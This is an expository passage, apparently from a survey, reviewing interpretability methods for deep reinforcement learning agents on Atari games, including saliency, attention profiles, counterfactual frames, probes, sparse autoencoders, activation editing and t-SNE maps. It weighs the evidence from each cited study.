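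The experiment shows that the digits influenced this agent's actions, but not that the agent used them to guide its route. Unfamiliar digits could simply have disturbed the network. Atrey and colleagues single out the resets and the random numbers, which both put the digits out of order, as the changes that degraded performance. If a fixed score did less harm, that would count against the route explanation, because a fixed score carries no information about progress.

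Their last experiment examined enemies, which seemed more salient when close to the player. Using the blurring method on 1,000 frames of ordinary play, they found weak correlations between distance and saliency, from −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. These are in the expected direction, although the paper describes them as no correlation. When they then moved the enemies closer or farther away, only one enemy still showed a significant correlation, of −0.126, and none did with the object-removal method. Something other than distance probably caused most of the original pattern. The experiment again measured saliency, so it does not show whether the agent avoids nearby enemies.

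### Attention profiles

Researchers who choose single frames can easily find a pattern they already expect. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead averages saliency over many frames and then tests one result by changing the game. The researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman. One of these algorithms, QR-DQN, is a value-based algorithm that, like Rainbow, predicts a distribution of returns for each action. All the agents had the same convolutional layers and a last hidden layer of 512 units.

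An attention profile records how much relevance falls on each object. The calculation uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) twice. The first pass divides the network's output among the units of the last hidden layer, and the method keeps the smallest set of units that accounts for at least 90% of the total. The second pass starts from each of these units in turn, with a relevance of 1, and traces it back to the pixels. The profile value of an object o is

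h(o) = (1/|X|) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(x)

where X is a set of 50 inputs, Rₖ(x) is the relevance of unit k for input x, and Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(x) is the part of that unit's map that falls on the object's pixels.

Suppose one input activates two units, with relevances of 3 and 1. The first unit's map puts 0.8 on the bricks and 0.2 on the ball, and the second unit's map puts 0.2 on the bricks and 0.8 on the ball. The bricks get 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.6 and the ball gets 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.4, so their shares are 65% and 35%.

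The method needs a label for every object. For the Atari games, the researchers read the positions of moving objects from the console's memory and marked static objects by their fixed place on the screen. They built profiles only from inputs in which every object was present and none overlapped. A profile has no entry for distance or speed, because neither corresponds to a set of pixels.

The formula adds up the relevance of all of an object's pixels, so large objects tend to get larger shares. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball in their own version of Pong, the ball's share rose even in an untrained network. So a 60% share for the bricks doesn't mean they matter more than the ball. Comparing the algorithms on the same frames is safer, because the bricks are the same size for all of them.

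In Breakout, relevance first shifted from the bricks and on-screen score to the ball and paddle for all four algorithms, before the agents' scores improved noticeably. The bricks' share of relevance later rose to about 60% in the value-based agents (DQN and QR-DQN) but stayed at about 20% in A2C and PPO. The DQN agents finished with roughly 200 points, while agents trained with the other three algorithms finished with roughly 400. Since QR-DQN scored well despite its high brick share, that share alone can't explain why DQN did worse.

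DQN and QR-DQN differed from A2C and PPO in the same way with two gradient methods and with blurring. The difference may still partly reflect what the networks have to output, since the remaining bricks help a DQN predict reward.

In all four games, agents trained with the same algorithm had more similar profiles than agents trained with different algorithms. The separation between algorithms ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pacman, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The algorithms also differed in settings such as the learning rate, so the separation reflects each algorithm together with its settings.

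### Recolouring the bricks

If the value-based agents depend on the bricks, changing how the bricks look should hurt them more than it hurts A2C and PPO. The researchers recoloured the bricks and measured

Δr = (r_changed − r_original) / r_original

where each r is an agent's average reward over ten episodes. A value of 0 means that the agent played as well as before, and −1 means that it earned nothing. For DQN and QR-DQN, Δr approached −1 during training. For A2C and PPO, it stayed near 0. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above it, a region with a similar number of pixels, and found no measurable effect on any of the four algorithms.

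This is good evidence that the value-based agents depended on the bricks' appearance, but it is less clear what they used the bricks for. A reward near zero means that the agent hardly ever returned the ball, and returning the ball doesn't require looking at the bricks. So the new colour, which reaches the network only as a change in brightness, seems to have disrupted the network's response to the ball as well. To test an explanation such as "the DQN watches the bricks to plan a tunnel", we would need to keep the bricks' usual colours and move the gaps in the wall.

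The researchers suspected that replay memory was partly responsible, since it lets an agent learn repeatedly from rare events such as unusual brick patterns. They trained more DQN and QR-DQN agents with memories ranging from 100 to 1,000,000 transitions. The brick share rose from about 25% with small memories to about 60% with large ones, and the DQNs with small memories coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN. Changing one training setting gives firmer evidence than comparing whole algorithms, but each average covers only three agents. Memory size could also affect both the brick share and the fragility without one causing the other.

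Breakout was the only Atari game with such a test, so the profiles for the other three only describe relevance. The researchers ran another behavioural test on A2C agents in their own Pong game, which had two balls. They tested 20 agents from each version of the game, giving each agent 100 trials in which it could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball with the larger share in their profile. Agents trained in a version where the second ball earned nothing still played it sometimes, which is consistent with their profiles, where it still had some relevance. A choice between two balls is easier to interpret than a fall in total reward, which could have many causes.

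### Does a DQN use the score display?

When a player clears the first wall in Breakout, an identical wall appears, and only the score distinguishes the new screen from the first. The best agents in 2016 scored about 450 points out of a possible 896, and the first wall is worth 448. Zahavy and colleagues suspected that year that the agents relied so heavily on the score digits that they failed to treat the second wall as the same task. Their gradient maps showed that the score pixels affected a DQN's value estimates in several games. They suggested training an agent without those pixels but did not do so.

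The later interventions tested related but different questions. Atrey and colleagues found that changing the digits changed play, but they tested an A2C agent in Amidar. The recolouring control in *Attention Trajectories* included DQNs playing Breakout, but it changed the colour of the display, not the number on it. A network that responds to the shape of the digits could be unaffected by a new colour.

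The recolouring test also measured only reward, whereas Zahavy and colleagues' claim was about the DQN's estimates. The score may affect those estimates without changing which move the DQN chooses, which would fit both findings. The evidence does not establish this, and the cause of the plateau at 450 points remains unknown.

Breakout is unusually well suited to testing whether a DQN uses the displayed score. The wall is full at a score of 0, when the game starts, and again at 448, on the second screen, so an experimenter can show either score above a full wall and still have a picture that occurs in the game. If the DQN plays well when the score reads 0 and badly when it reads 448, the digits caused the difference. If its Q-values change but its play doesn't, it uses the digits only to predict future reward.

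### Agents in unfamiliar states

When an agent fails in a changed game, the explanation may be wrong, or what the agent learned may not extend to states it has rarely met. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) examined the second possibility in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a value-based agent in Amidar. They distinguished states the agent reaches through its own play, states it could reach but normally doesn't, and states that no sequence of moves can reach. The agent made poor decisions in states only slightly different from its usual ones, although the experimenters had not searched for states that would make it fail.

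An explanation based on recorded play may hold only in situations the agent usually encounters. For example, "the agent avoids enemies" may be accurate along its usual path but false in a nearby corridor. A researcher can measure how far the explanation holds by making increasingly large changes to the game and noting where the agent's behaviour stops matching the prediction.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on simplified Atari games, because poor results on harder ones would be unsurprising, since people struggle with those too. Agents trained with several algorithms did much worse on the simpler versions, while people did not. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agents had relied on shortcuts, meaning regularities that happen to hold in the original game.

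A simplified game can be a strong test of an explanation. For example, if an agent crosses a road by watching for gaps in the traffic, it should cross easily when all the cars are parked and the way is clear. If it gets stuck, it must depend on something else, such as the usual timing of the cars. But parked cars are also unfamiliar to the agent, and this test alone doesn't show which regularity it uses. Stopping one lane at a time, or slowing the cars gradually, would help identify it.

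### Generated states

All these tests depend on a person thinking of a useful change. A generative network, which learns to produce images like those in its training data, can produce the changes instead. The interpreter chooses a frame and an action that the agent did not take, and the network generates a counterfactual state, which is a similar frame in which the agent would take that action. Suppose an agent in Ms. Pacman moves left, and the counterfactual frame for moving right differs only in that a ghost is now on the left. The ghost's position is then a possible reason for the original move.

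Searching the pixels directly for a change that alters the agent's action usually fails, because changes too faint for a person to see can alter a network's output. The search therefore has to be limited to images that look like the game. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual state explanations for reinforcement learning agents via generative deep learning*, trained a network to redraw frames from a compressed code, then altered part of the code until it corresponded to a different action. Their Atari agents were trained with policy-gradient methods.

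*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) groups recorded frames by the action the agent took in each and trains a generator to translate frames from one group to another. Training rewards the generator for frames that look real and fit the new action, and for translations that can be reversed to recover the original frame. The method needs only frames and actions, so it works for a DQN as well as a policy-gradient agent. During training, a network separate from the agent scores how well a frame fits the new action, so the interpreter has to run the agent on the finished frame to check that it chooses that action.

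Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2020), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, search for frames that produce a chosen pattern of Q-values. If G turns a code z into a frame, the search looks for

z* = argmax T( Q(G(z), ·) )

where T is a score for the pattern. Setting T to the highest Q-value minus the lowest finds states of high importance, and setting it to minus the highest Q-value finds states in which every action looks bad.

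In one search, Rupprecht and colleagues looked for Seaquest frames that maximised the Q-value of each action. As Atrey and colleagues quote them, many of the resulting frames showed a nearly empty oxygen meter, whichever action the search favoured. Rupprecht and colleagues argued that going up is the only sensible move when oxygen is low, so the agent had not learned the importance of surfacing. When they then let the agent play, it died mainly of suffocation.

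The recorded deaths are much better evidence than the generated frames. Zahavy and colleagues note that a player in Seaquest loses a life by surfacing without a diver on board, so surfacing is not always sensible when oxygen is low. The frames would support the conclusion more strongly if they all showed a diver on board. One would also need to know how often low oxygen appears in the generator's training frames, since a generator tends to reproduce what is most common in its training data.

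A generated frame can be impossible in the game because the generator learns how frames look, not the rules that produce them. It might draw a ghost inside a wall, or a Breakout score of 300 above an untouched first wall of bricks. It could also produce four input frames for a DQN that each show the ball in a plausible place but together show it moving in a way it never could. Other frames look normal, but no series of moves leads to them.

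Searching for frames with extreme Q-values makes this problem worse, because a DQN's estimates for impossible frames can be far too high or too low, and the search tends to select those frames.

The remedy is to treat a generated frame as a suggestion and recreate the difference it shows inside the game. In the Ms. Pacman example, the interpreter would return to the original state, move the ghost to the left by a route it could have taken, and check whether the agent now goes right. In Seaquest, the interpreter would lower the oxygen with and without a diver on board and compare how often the agent surfaces.

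## What the hidden units encode

By moving a ghost, researchers can show that it affects the agent's choice, but to learn how the network represents the ghost, they have to look at the hidden units between the screen and the Q-values.

### Images that excite a unit

A simple way to study a unit is to record its activation over many frames and look at the frames where the activation is highest. A unit in a convolutional layer receives input from only part of the screen, so one can crop each frame to that part.

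In *An Atari Model Zoo*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) released software for inspecting hidden units, along with agents trained by seven algorithms on 55 Atari games. Three of the algorithms are value-based: DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X (a dueling variant of DQN). They watched videos of Seaquest that showed the activations beside the game, and found a unit in Ape-X's third convolutional layer that seemed to detect submarines. The image patches that activated it most did contain submarines.

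The top patches show only what a unit responds to most strongly. This unit might also be moderately active for divers. Labelling a sample of frames would show how often a submarine is present when the unit is active, and how often the unit is active when a submarine is present.

Units in the first layer connect directly to the pixels, so we can view their weights as small pictures. In the value-based agents, some of these look like rough edge detectors. The first-layer weights are also larger for the newest of the four input frames than for the older ones. Such and colleagues ranked the 55 games by how much weight DQN gives to the older frames. Six of the top twelve were among eight games that an earlier study, using a different measure, had identified as needing memory. This is some evidence that the weights reflect what each game requires, although a large first-layer weight has no effect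 if later layers don't use the unit's output.

A program can also create an image, rather than search recorded frames, by adjusting the pixels until a chosen unit is as active as possible. For the first output unit of a Rainbow agent in Seaquest, this produced an image with recognisable submarine positions and a seabed. The images for DQN's outputs were not interpretable. The comparison is uneven because Rainbow's first output represents the probability of a low return, while DQN's is a Q-value. A fairer test would create an image that maximises Rainbow's Q-value and compare it with DQN's image.

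### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information, such as the ball's height. It predicts the variable y as a weighted sum of the activations:

ŷ = u · h(s) + c

The researcher fits u and c on some recorded states and measures the error on others, leaving the DQN unchanged. Atari games are convenient for probing because the console's memory holds only 1,024 bits, which describe the full state of the game. In 2019, Anand and colleagues took their labels from this memory when they used probes to compare networks trained on Atari frames.

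A successful probe shows that the information is present but, as *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) stresses, not that the network uses it. Suppose one unit's activation equals the ball's height, and another's equals the ball's height plus the score. A probe can recover the score exactly by subtracting the first from the second. But if the second unit's output weights are all zero, the score does not affect any Q-value.

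The last hidden layer of a DQN can hold a lot of information that the agent doesn't use to choose actions. With 18 actions, the order of the Q-values depends only on the differences between the actions' weight vectors, and these differences span at most 17 of the layer's 512 dimensions. Activity in the other 495 can't affect which action the agent takes, but a probe can still detect it.

Random convolutional filters preserve much of what is on the screen, so a probe may work well on a network that has learned nothing. The probe's accuracy on a trained DQN is more informative when compared with its accuracy on an untrained copy.

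### Matching units to logical concepts

In *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) start with a unit and look for a description of when it is active, whereas probing starts with a variable and looks for it in the activations. They first define simple concepts that are true or false in each state, such as "the player's cards add up to 17". They then search for combinations of up to five of these concepts, joined with "and", "or" and "not", and keep the formula that best matches when the unit is active.

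The measure of a match is the Jaccard similarity,

J = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|

where A is the set of states in which the unit is active and C is the set in which the formula is true. If a unit is active in 50 states, the formula is true in 40, and the two overlap in 36, then J is 36/54, or 0.67.

Jiang and colleagues applied the method to DQNs for blackjack and Lunar Lander, and to a PPO agent for a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls. All the networks were small, with 64 units per hidden layer, and received a short list of numbers instead of pixels. These are four of the units in the blackjack DQN:

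| Unit | Best formula | J | Weight for sticking | Weight for hitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Player has 17 to 21 | 0.92 | 0.371 | 0.157 |
| 13 | Player has 6 to 10 | 0.79 | −0.811 | −0.352 |
| 17 | Dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | −0.195 | −0.083 |
| 6 | Player does not have 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 | 0.078 | −0.189 |

An active unit contributes its activation times its weight for each action to that action's Q-value. When the hand is 6, unit 13 has an activation of 2.04, so it lowers the value of sticking by 1.66 and that of hitting by 0.72. This favours hitting by 0.94, which makes sense because another card can't take a hand of 6 over 21.

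A high similarity score means less when the formula is true in most states. If 89% of the sampled hands were something other than 9, 10 or 11, a unit that was active in every state would match unit 6's formula with a J of 0.89. Each score should therefore be compared with the score an always-active unit would get.

Jiang and colleagues tested their descriptions by changing the state so that a unit's formula became false. In blackjack, reducing a hand of 20 to 14 against a dealer's 9 turned unit 28 off, and the agent switched from sticking to hitting. In Lunar Lander, moving the craft from the right of centre to the left turned off a unit associated with firing the left engine, and the agent fired the main engine instead.

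These tests support the descriptions of when the units are active. They are weaker evidence that the units caused the actions, because changing a hand from 20 to 14 alters the input to every unit, and any competent blackjack player would change its move. The missing test is to keep the hand at 20, set unit 28 to zero, and see whether the agent still sticks.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single units are often hard to describe because a network can represent more concepts than it has units. It represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and these directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it works best when few of the concepts are relevant at once.

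A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. It is a second network that rewrites the activations x as a longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs x from them:

z = TopK( W(x − b) + c )

x̂ = Dz + b

Each column of D is the direction of one feature. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so the training loss can be the reconstruction error alone, ‖x − x̂‖². Other versions replace TopK with a penalty on the total activity of the features.

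Suppose two units both have an activation of 2. An autoencoder could reconstruct these activations with one feature for each unit, or with a single feature whose direction weights both units equally. If k, the number of features that can be active at once, is 1, only the single shared feature can reconstruct them exactly. A person still has to look at the frames that activate this feature to determine whether it corresponds to anything in the game.

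Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, use a loss with three terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + β Σ |zⱼ| + α ‖G(z) − ℓ‖²

The second term is the activity penalty. The third trains a linear function G to predict the agent's action scores ℓ from the features, so that the features retain the information that matters for behaviour. The agent was a Transformer trained partly with A2C, but a similar term could help with a DQN, whose action gaps can be so small that a slight reconstruction error changes the action.

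### A Ms. Pacman DQN in 2,048 features

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models* (DuPlessie, 2024) applied the method to a small DQN, with fewer than 880,000 weights, that plays Ms. Pacman. The DQN received a single colour frame instead of four grey ones and chose among nine joystick positions at every fifth frame. After 20,000 training games, it averaged 2,227 points.

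The agent then played 20,000 more games to supply activations for the autoencoder, which expanded the 512 units of the last hidden layer into 2,048 features and allowed 50 of them to be active at a time. Almost 80% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in 1,000 test games. With 50 active at a time, the remaining 400 or so were each active in about 12% of frames on average. DuPlessie considers features that are active in more than about 10% of frames unlikely to be interpretable, although many of the live features were active much less often than that.

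Feature 55 is one of the readable ones. It is active in 1.05% of frames, mainly when the player is moving left along the bottom of the screen. Because the Q-values are weighted sums of the layer's activations, its effect on them is easy to calculate:

ΔQ(a) = zⱼ (wₐ · dⱼ)

where zⱼ is the feature's activation, dⱼ its direction and wₐ the output weights for action a. Feature 55 favours carrying on or turning up, and counts against turning back towards pellets that the player has already eaten.

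Feature 1410 is active in 2.39% of frames, when the player is losing its last life. It favours moving up and to the right, although the joystick has no effect by then. DuPlessie calls such features "useless" in the slides, and the paper argues that the DQN learned the concept even though it did not help training.

That conclusion is doubtful for a value-based agent. Once the last life is gone, no more reward can follow, so the correct Q-value of every action is zero. A feature that recognises this moment would reduce the DQN's training error even though it can't improve any move. If that is its role, it should lower all nine Q-values together, and the preference for up and right would be a harmless by-product. Averaging ΔQ over all nine actions would test this.

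### Do live features approach a true number?

In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, DuPlessie (2026) repeated the procedure with 24 DQNs, whose average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411. About 70% to 85% of the features in each autoencoder were dead. The best DQNs tended to have a moderate number of live features, while those with the fewest or the most did worse. DuPlessie suggests that the autoencoders may be capturing the "true" number of features that the game requires, and that additional ones don't help.

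The statistical link is modest: a curve fitted to the 24 points explains 33% of the variation in score, or 27% after adjusting for the number of terms (p = 0.015). Features may also die for reasons unrelated to the game. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace many dead features to a constant offset in the activations.

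Suppose one unit's activation is always close to 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A feature whose starting weight for that unit is 0.01 receives a constant input of about +10 and is always active. If the weight is −0.01, the feature receives about −10, and the other units cannot activate it. A feature that is never active gets no training signal through its own weights, so it can remain dead for a very long time.

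Simon and colleagues measure the offset by the ratio

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where μ lists the average activation of each unit and σ its standard deviation. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of features that never made it into the top k at the start of training. Setting the autoencoder's bias b to the average activation before training removed the deaths caused by the offset. Some layers still had many dead features because nearly all of their variation lay along a few directions. Rescaling the activations to vary equally in every direction fixed those too.

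None of their models played games, so the result may not apply to a DQN. The last hidden layer has an offset because its activations are never negative, but the offset need not be large. If the input to each unit followed a bell curve centred on zero, γ would be only 0.68. With DuPlessie's settings, Simon and colleagues' formula for the start of training gives 80% dead features at a γ of about 4. Even then, training might revive many of them, because the bias can learn an offset of that size fairly quickly. γ has to be measured in the Ms. Pacman DQNs.

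Retraining all 24 autoencoders on the same recorded activations, once with the bias set to the average activation and once with the rescaling as well, could separate the two explanations. If the number of live features approximates the true number of features, it should barely change and should still be related to the DQN's score. If most dead features result from the offset or the few dominant directions, the number of live features should rise sharply. Its relationship with score might then disappear, or turn out to be a relationship between score and γ.

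Repeating each run with different random starting weights would show how much the count varies for a single DQN. Changing the number of available features would test whether the count depends on it, which a true count shouldn't. In a protein model, Simon and colleagues found that autoencoders with the corrected bias captured 100 known biological concepts with 2,048 features, 121 with 4,096 and 127 with 8,192, so the count kept growing, but more slowly.

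Feature 63 in the 24-agent study also seems to combine two concepts. In most frames where it is active, it favours heading for the power-up in the top right corner, but in others it favours moving right to catch a ghost. DuPlessie argues that a shortage of features can't explain this, because so many dead ones were available. But dead features receive no training signal, so they may not have been available in practice.

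Dead features are part of the autoencoder, but the DQN itself can have dormant neurons, which are units whose average activation is close to zero compared with the rest of their layer. Sokar and colleagues reported in 2023 that dormant neurons accumulate as DQNs train. Of the 24 autoencoders, 17 had fewer live features than the 512 units they were describing, which is surprising if all 512 units are in use, but less so if many are dormant.

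### i-DQN

An alternative is to design the DQN so that its hidden layer is easier to read. Annasamy and Sycara (2019), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, did this with i-DQN. Its convolutional layers turn the screen into a list of 256 numbers, h(s). For each action, the network also stores a set of keys, which are lists of the same length, and each key has a fixed value between −25 and 25. The network compares h(s) with the keys and averages their values, giving more weight to closer matches:

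wᵢ = exp( h(s) · kᵢ ) / Σⱼ exp( h(s) · kⱼ )

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ

Suppose the keys for moving right have values of −10, 5 and 25, and their weights in the current state are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The Q-value is −1 + 0.5 + 20 = 19.5, mostly because the state resembles the third key. Training adjusts the keys, the rest of the network, and a decoder that redraws the screen from h(s). The decoder can also turn a key into a picture of what it stands for.

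In Ms. Pacman, the pictures for keys with a value of 25 showed yellow blobs in many places. Annasamy and Sycara suggest that the blobs are player positions that the network had memorised. To test how well the pictures explain the agent, they compared each new screen with the pictures instead of the keys. This led to the same action in about 31% of cases, compared with 11% for a random choice among nine actions. But three actions made up nearly 65% of the agent's moves, so always guessing the most common one would be right at least 21% of the time. The pictures therefore explain little of what the agent does.

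The tests in which the agent ignored an extra pellet and failed against an inverted formation of ships are better evidence for memorisation. In the pellet test, the agent's weights remained concentrated on a few keys, which Annasamy and Sycara take as a sign that h(s) did not encode the pellet at all. They conclude that the features were shallow and that the agent had overfitted to the sequences of play in its training. Comparing h(s) with and without the pellet would directly test whether h(s) encodes it.

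This conclusion is about an i-DQN trained for 10 million frames, a fraction of the usual training for a DQN. Even so, the agent scored 6,132 points in Ms. Pacman, compared with 2,251 for a double DQN trained for equally long. When Annasamy and Sycara gave the redrawing task ten times more weight, the pictures became clearer but the score fell to 3,245.

### Editing activations

To show that a network uses a feature, one has to change the feature inside the network. The crudest method is to switch units off. *How Do You Act?* (2020) set between 5% and 90% of the units in a layer of an actor network to zero and recorded how its behaviour broke down. An actor network outputs actions directly, so it is not a DQN.

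In activation patching, a more precise method, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. For a DQN, the inputs could be two Ms. Pacman screens that differ only in the position of a ghost. Copying a few units at a time would show which ones carry the ghost's position to the Q-values. Copying a whole layer would be uninformative, because everything after that layer depends on it alone, so the Q-values would become those of the other screen.

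Researchers can also add a direction to the activations throughout a run. A common choice, which *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) describes as a baseline, is the difference between the average activations in examples that show a behaviour and examples that don't:

h ← h + α ( mean of h with the behaviour − mean of h without it )

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) is the best-known example of steering a game-playing agent by editing its activations. When a "top-right vector" was added to the activations of a maze-solving network, the network often went all the way to the top right-hand corner instead of stopping short. In 2025, Bush and colleagues used directions found by linear probes to change the route planned by an agent playing the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) edits sparse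 autoencoder features while a group of robots is moving. All three studies used networks that output a policy.

The closest equivalent for a DQN seems to be DuPlessie's removal of single features. Feature 748, for example, is most active when the player leaves the bottom right-hand corner after collecting a power-up. Removing it raises the Q-values for moving down or right, back towards the corner. DuPlessie reports this shift in Q-values but not a change in how the agent plays.

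Changing a DQN's chosen action by editing its last hidden layer would be easy but would prove little, because adding a positive multiple of w_left − w_right to the activations raises the Q-value for left relative to right whatever the agent has learned. Edits to earlier layers are more informative, but a successful one can still mislead. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) studied language models and found that the added vectors were 26 and 77 times as long as the typical natural change in the activations. Edits of natural size had little effect, and the large ones changed the output without recreating the state that the models normally use.

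A stronger test of feature 748 would be to remove it for whole games and count how often the player turns back into the corner it has just cleared. Unlike adding a large vector, removing the feature can't push the activations far beyond their usual range. As a control, one could remove other features that are active equally often and whose removal shifts the Q-values by similar amounts. If only the removal of feature 748 sends the player back to the corner, the feature has the effect described.

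## Grouping states into a map of the policy

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to interpret single directions of the last hidden layer, or they can group game states that have similar activations across all 512 units. If thousands of states fall into a few groups, a diagram of the groups and the transitions between them could summarise how the agent plays.

### The Space Invaders map

In an early example published in 2015, Mnih and colleagues let a DQN play Space Invaders for two hours, recorded the activations of its last hidden layer, and used the t-SNE algorithm to place each state as a point on a flat map. They coloured each point by its highest Q-value. Screens full of enemy ships had high values, and so did nearly empty ones, because clearing the last ships brings a new formation. Half-cleared screens had lower values. Some neighbouring points came from screens that looked rather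 different. For instance, the bunkers that shelter the player could differ between them, but these matter little near the end of a level.

Part of this pattern was bound to appear. Each Q-value is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so for any two states

|Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)| ≤ ‖wₐ‖ · ‖h(s) − h(s′)‖

States with nearly the same activations must have nearly the same Q-values, so a smooth change of colour across the map reveals little about what the agent has learned. Looking at which screens end up as neighbours is more informative.

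### How t-SNE arranges the points

The algorithm (its full name is t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) tries to keep close neighbours together. For each pair of states, it computes a similarity pᵢⱼ from their activations, which falls with distance along a bell curve. It computes another similarity, qᵢⱼ, from their positions y on the map:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

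Each set of similarities adds up to 1 over all pairs. The algorithm starts from random positions and moves the points step by step to reduce the mismatch:

KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log( pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ )

Separating close neighbours carries a large penalty. A pair with p = 0.2 and q = 0.02 adds 0.46 to the total. Putting two dissimilar states side by side, with p = 0.02 and q = 0.2, adds −0.05 and is penalised only indirectly, because it leaves less similarity for the other pairs.

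The two similarity curves also have different shapes. Before rescaling, a similarity of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of about 1.2 on a standard bell curve and 1 on the map, while a similarity of 0.01 corresponds to about 3 on the bell curve and 10 on the map. The map therefore places moderately different states much farther apart than their activations are, which helps produce the clear gaps that make these maps look orderly.

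Points that lie close together on the map usually have similar activations. The distance between groups and the size of each group are much less informative, because the algorithm adjusts the width of each point's bell curve to how crowded its surroundings are. The layout also depends on the random seed and the number of states mapped. *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024) mapped about 25,000 states from a modified PPO agent and found that changing the seed or halving the number of states changed the layout drastically.

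### Colouring the map by hand

Zahavy and colleagues made the map into a tool for studying DQNs in Breakout, Seaquest and Pac-Man. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Let the trained DQN play, and record 120,000 states with their 512 activations, Q-values, actions and rewards.
2. Use principal component analysis to reduce the activations to the 50 directions along which they vary most.
3. Run a fast approximation of t-SNE on the result.
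4. Colour the points by value or time, or by features that someone has programmed for the game, such as the ball's position or the oxygen level.
5. Click on points to see their screens and saliency maps, follow the agent from one state to the next, and describe the groups.

A three-dimensional version of the map shows the agent's transitions as arrows. When a group of states has a clear entry and exit, Zahavy and colleagues call it an option, meaning a stretch of behaviour with its own starting and stopping conditions.

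The second step could remove important information because it selects the 50 directions by how much they vary rather than by how much they influence the choice of action. When action gaps are tiny compared with the Q-values, a difference that decides between two moves may vary too little to be kept.

### What the maps showed in three games

In Breakout, three groups, which differ in the ball's position and direction, cover the period when the agent digs a tunnel through the left side of the wall. Once the agent enters these groups, it stays in them until the tunnel is open, and the value rises as fewer bricks remain in the way. All the arrows to the groups with an open tunnel pass through one small area of the map. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that the agent's policy is to dig a tunnel on the left and then keep the ball above the wall for as long as possible.

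Some of this structure comes from the game. Bricks don't return until the wall is gone, so any player who clears a column passes from "no tunnel" to "tunnel" and can't go straight back. The agent's preference for the left side is better evidence of learning. Colouring the map by time also exposed a weakness in the agent's play: when only a few bricks are left, it keeps returning to the same states as the ball bounces along the same path without hitting any.

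In Seaquest, the groups separate states by oxygen level and number of divers on board. With a diver on board, the agent usually keeps shooting until its oxygen is nearly gone, then surfaces to refuel. In one group it surfaces too early, with oxygen to spare. Without a diver, it rises almost to the surface and keeps shooting there. The agent never explores the bottom of the screen or collects more than two divers, although the large bonus requires six. It scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts.

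The value estimates vary with the oxygen level and the number of enemies, but not with whether the agent has a diver or is about to refuel. Zahavy and colleagues infer that the agent had not learned what collecting a diver achieves. Discounting could explain part of this. If the oxygen will last another 30 seconds, or 450 decisions, the usual discount factor leaves only about 1% of any reward after refuelling, so even a correct Q-value would hardly rise when the agent has a diver. But just before refuelling, the diver determines whether the agent survives, so the lack of a rise then is better evidence of a fault.

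The claim that the agent mistook divers for enemies is more specific and has weaker support. In one saliency map, the network responds to a diver, and the agent shoots at it. A second map marks both a diver and an enemy, and a third does not mark the diver.

In Pac-Man, the groups differ in which pellets remain and where the agent is. The agent collected the four bonus pellets in a regular order: bottom left, top right, bottom right, then top left. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that it had learned a route through particular locations while avoiding the ghosts. Their main evidence is a histogram of when the agent reached each bonus pellet, which can be made from recorded play alone. Starting the agent from a different corner would show how much it depends on the route.

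The map was more useful for finding the effect of reward clipping in this game. States in which a 100-point bonus box was visible formed groups with low values. Clipping had reduced the box's reward to 1, the same as an ordinary pellet.

Maps can also reveal faults in training. In each game, the final states all fell into one area, which is consistent with their training targets containing no future reward. Starting states also had their own areas, but the DQN estimated their values incorrectly. At the start of a game, the earlier frames in the DQN's input are blank. Zahavy and colleagues suggest replacing these with copies of the first real frame and testing whether this helps.

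### Similar meaning or similar pixels

An Atari game shows much the same scenery each time it is played, so states with a similar meaning tend to look alike. Zhang and colleagues object that the earlier maps therefore can't show whether a DQN groups states by what is happening in the game or by how the screen looks. Even an untrained network would give two nearly identical screens similar activations.

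Zahavy and colleagues cite one group of Breakout states as evidence that the grouping is not purely visual. A bug in the emulator sometimes lets the ball pass through the wall before the tunnel is finished. These states form a separate group, with values as high as those of other tunnel states. But an unfinished tunnel also looks different from a finished one, so appearance could explain the separation.

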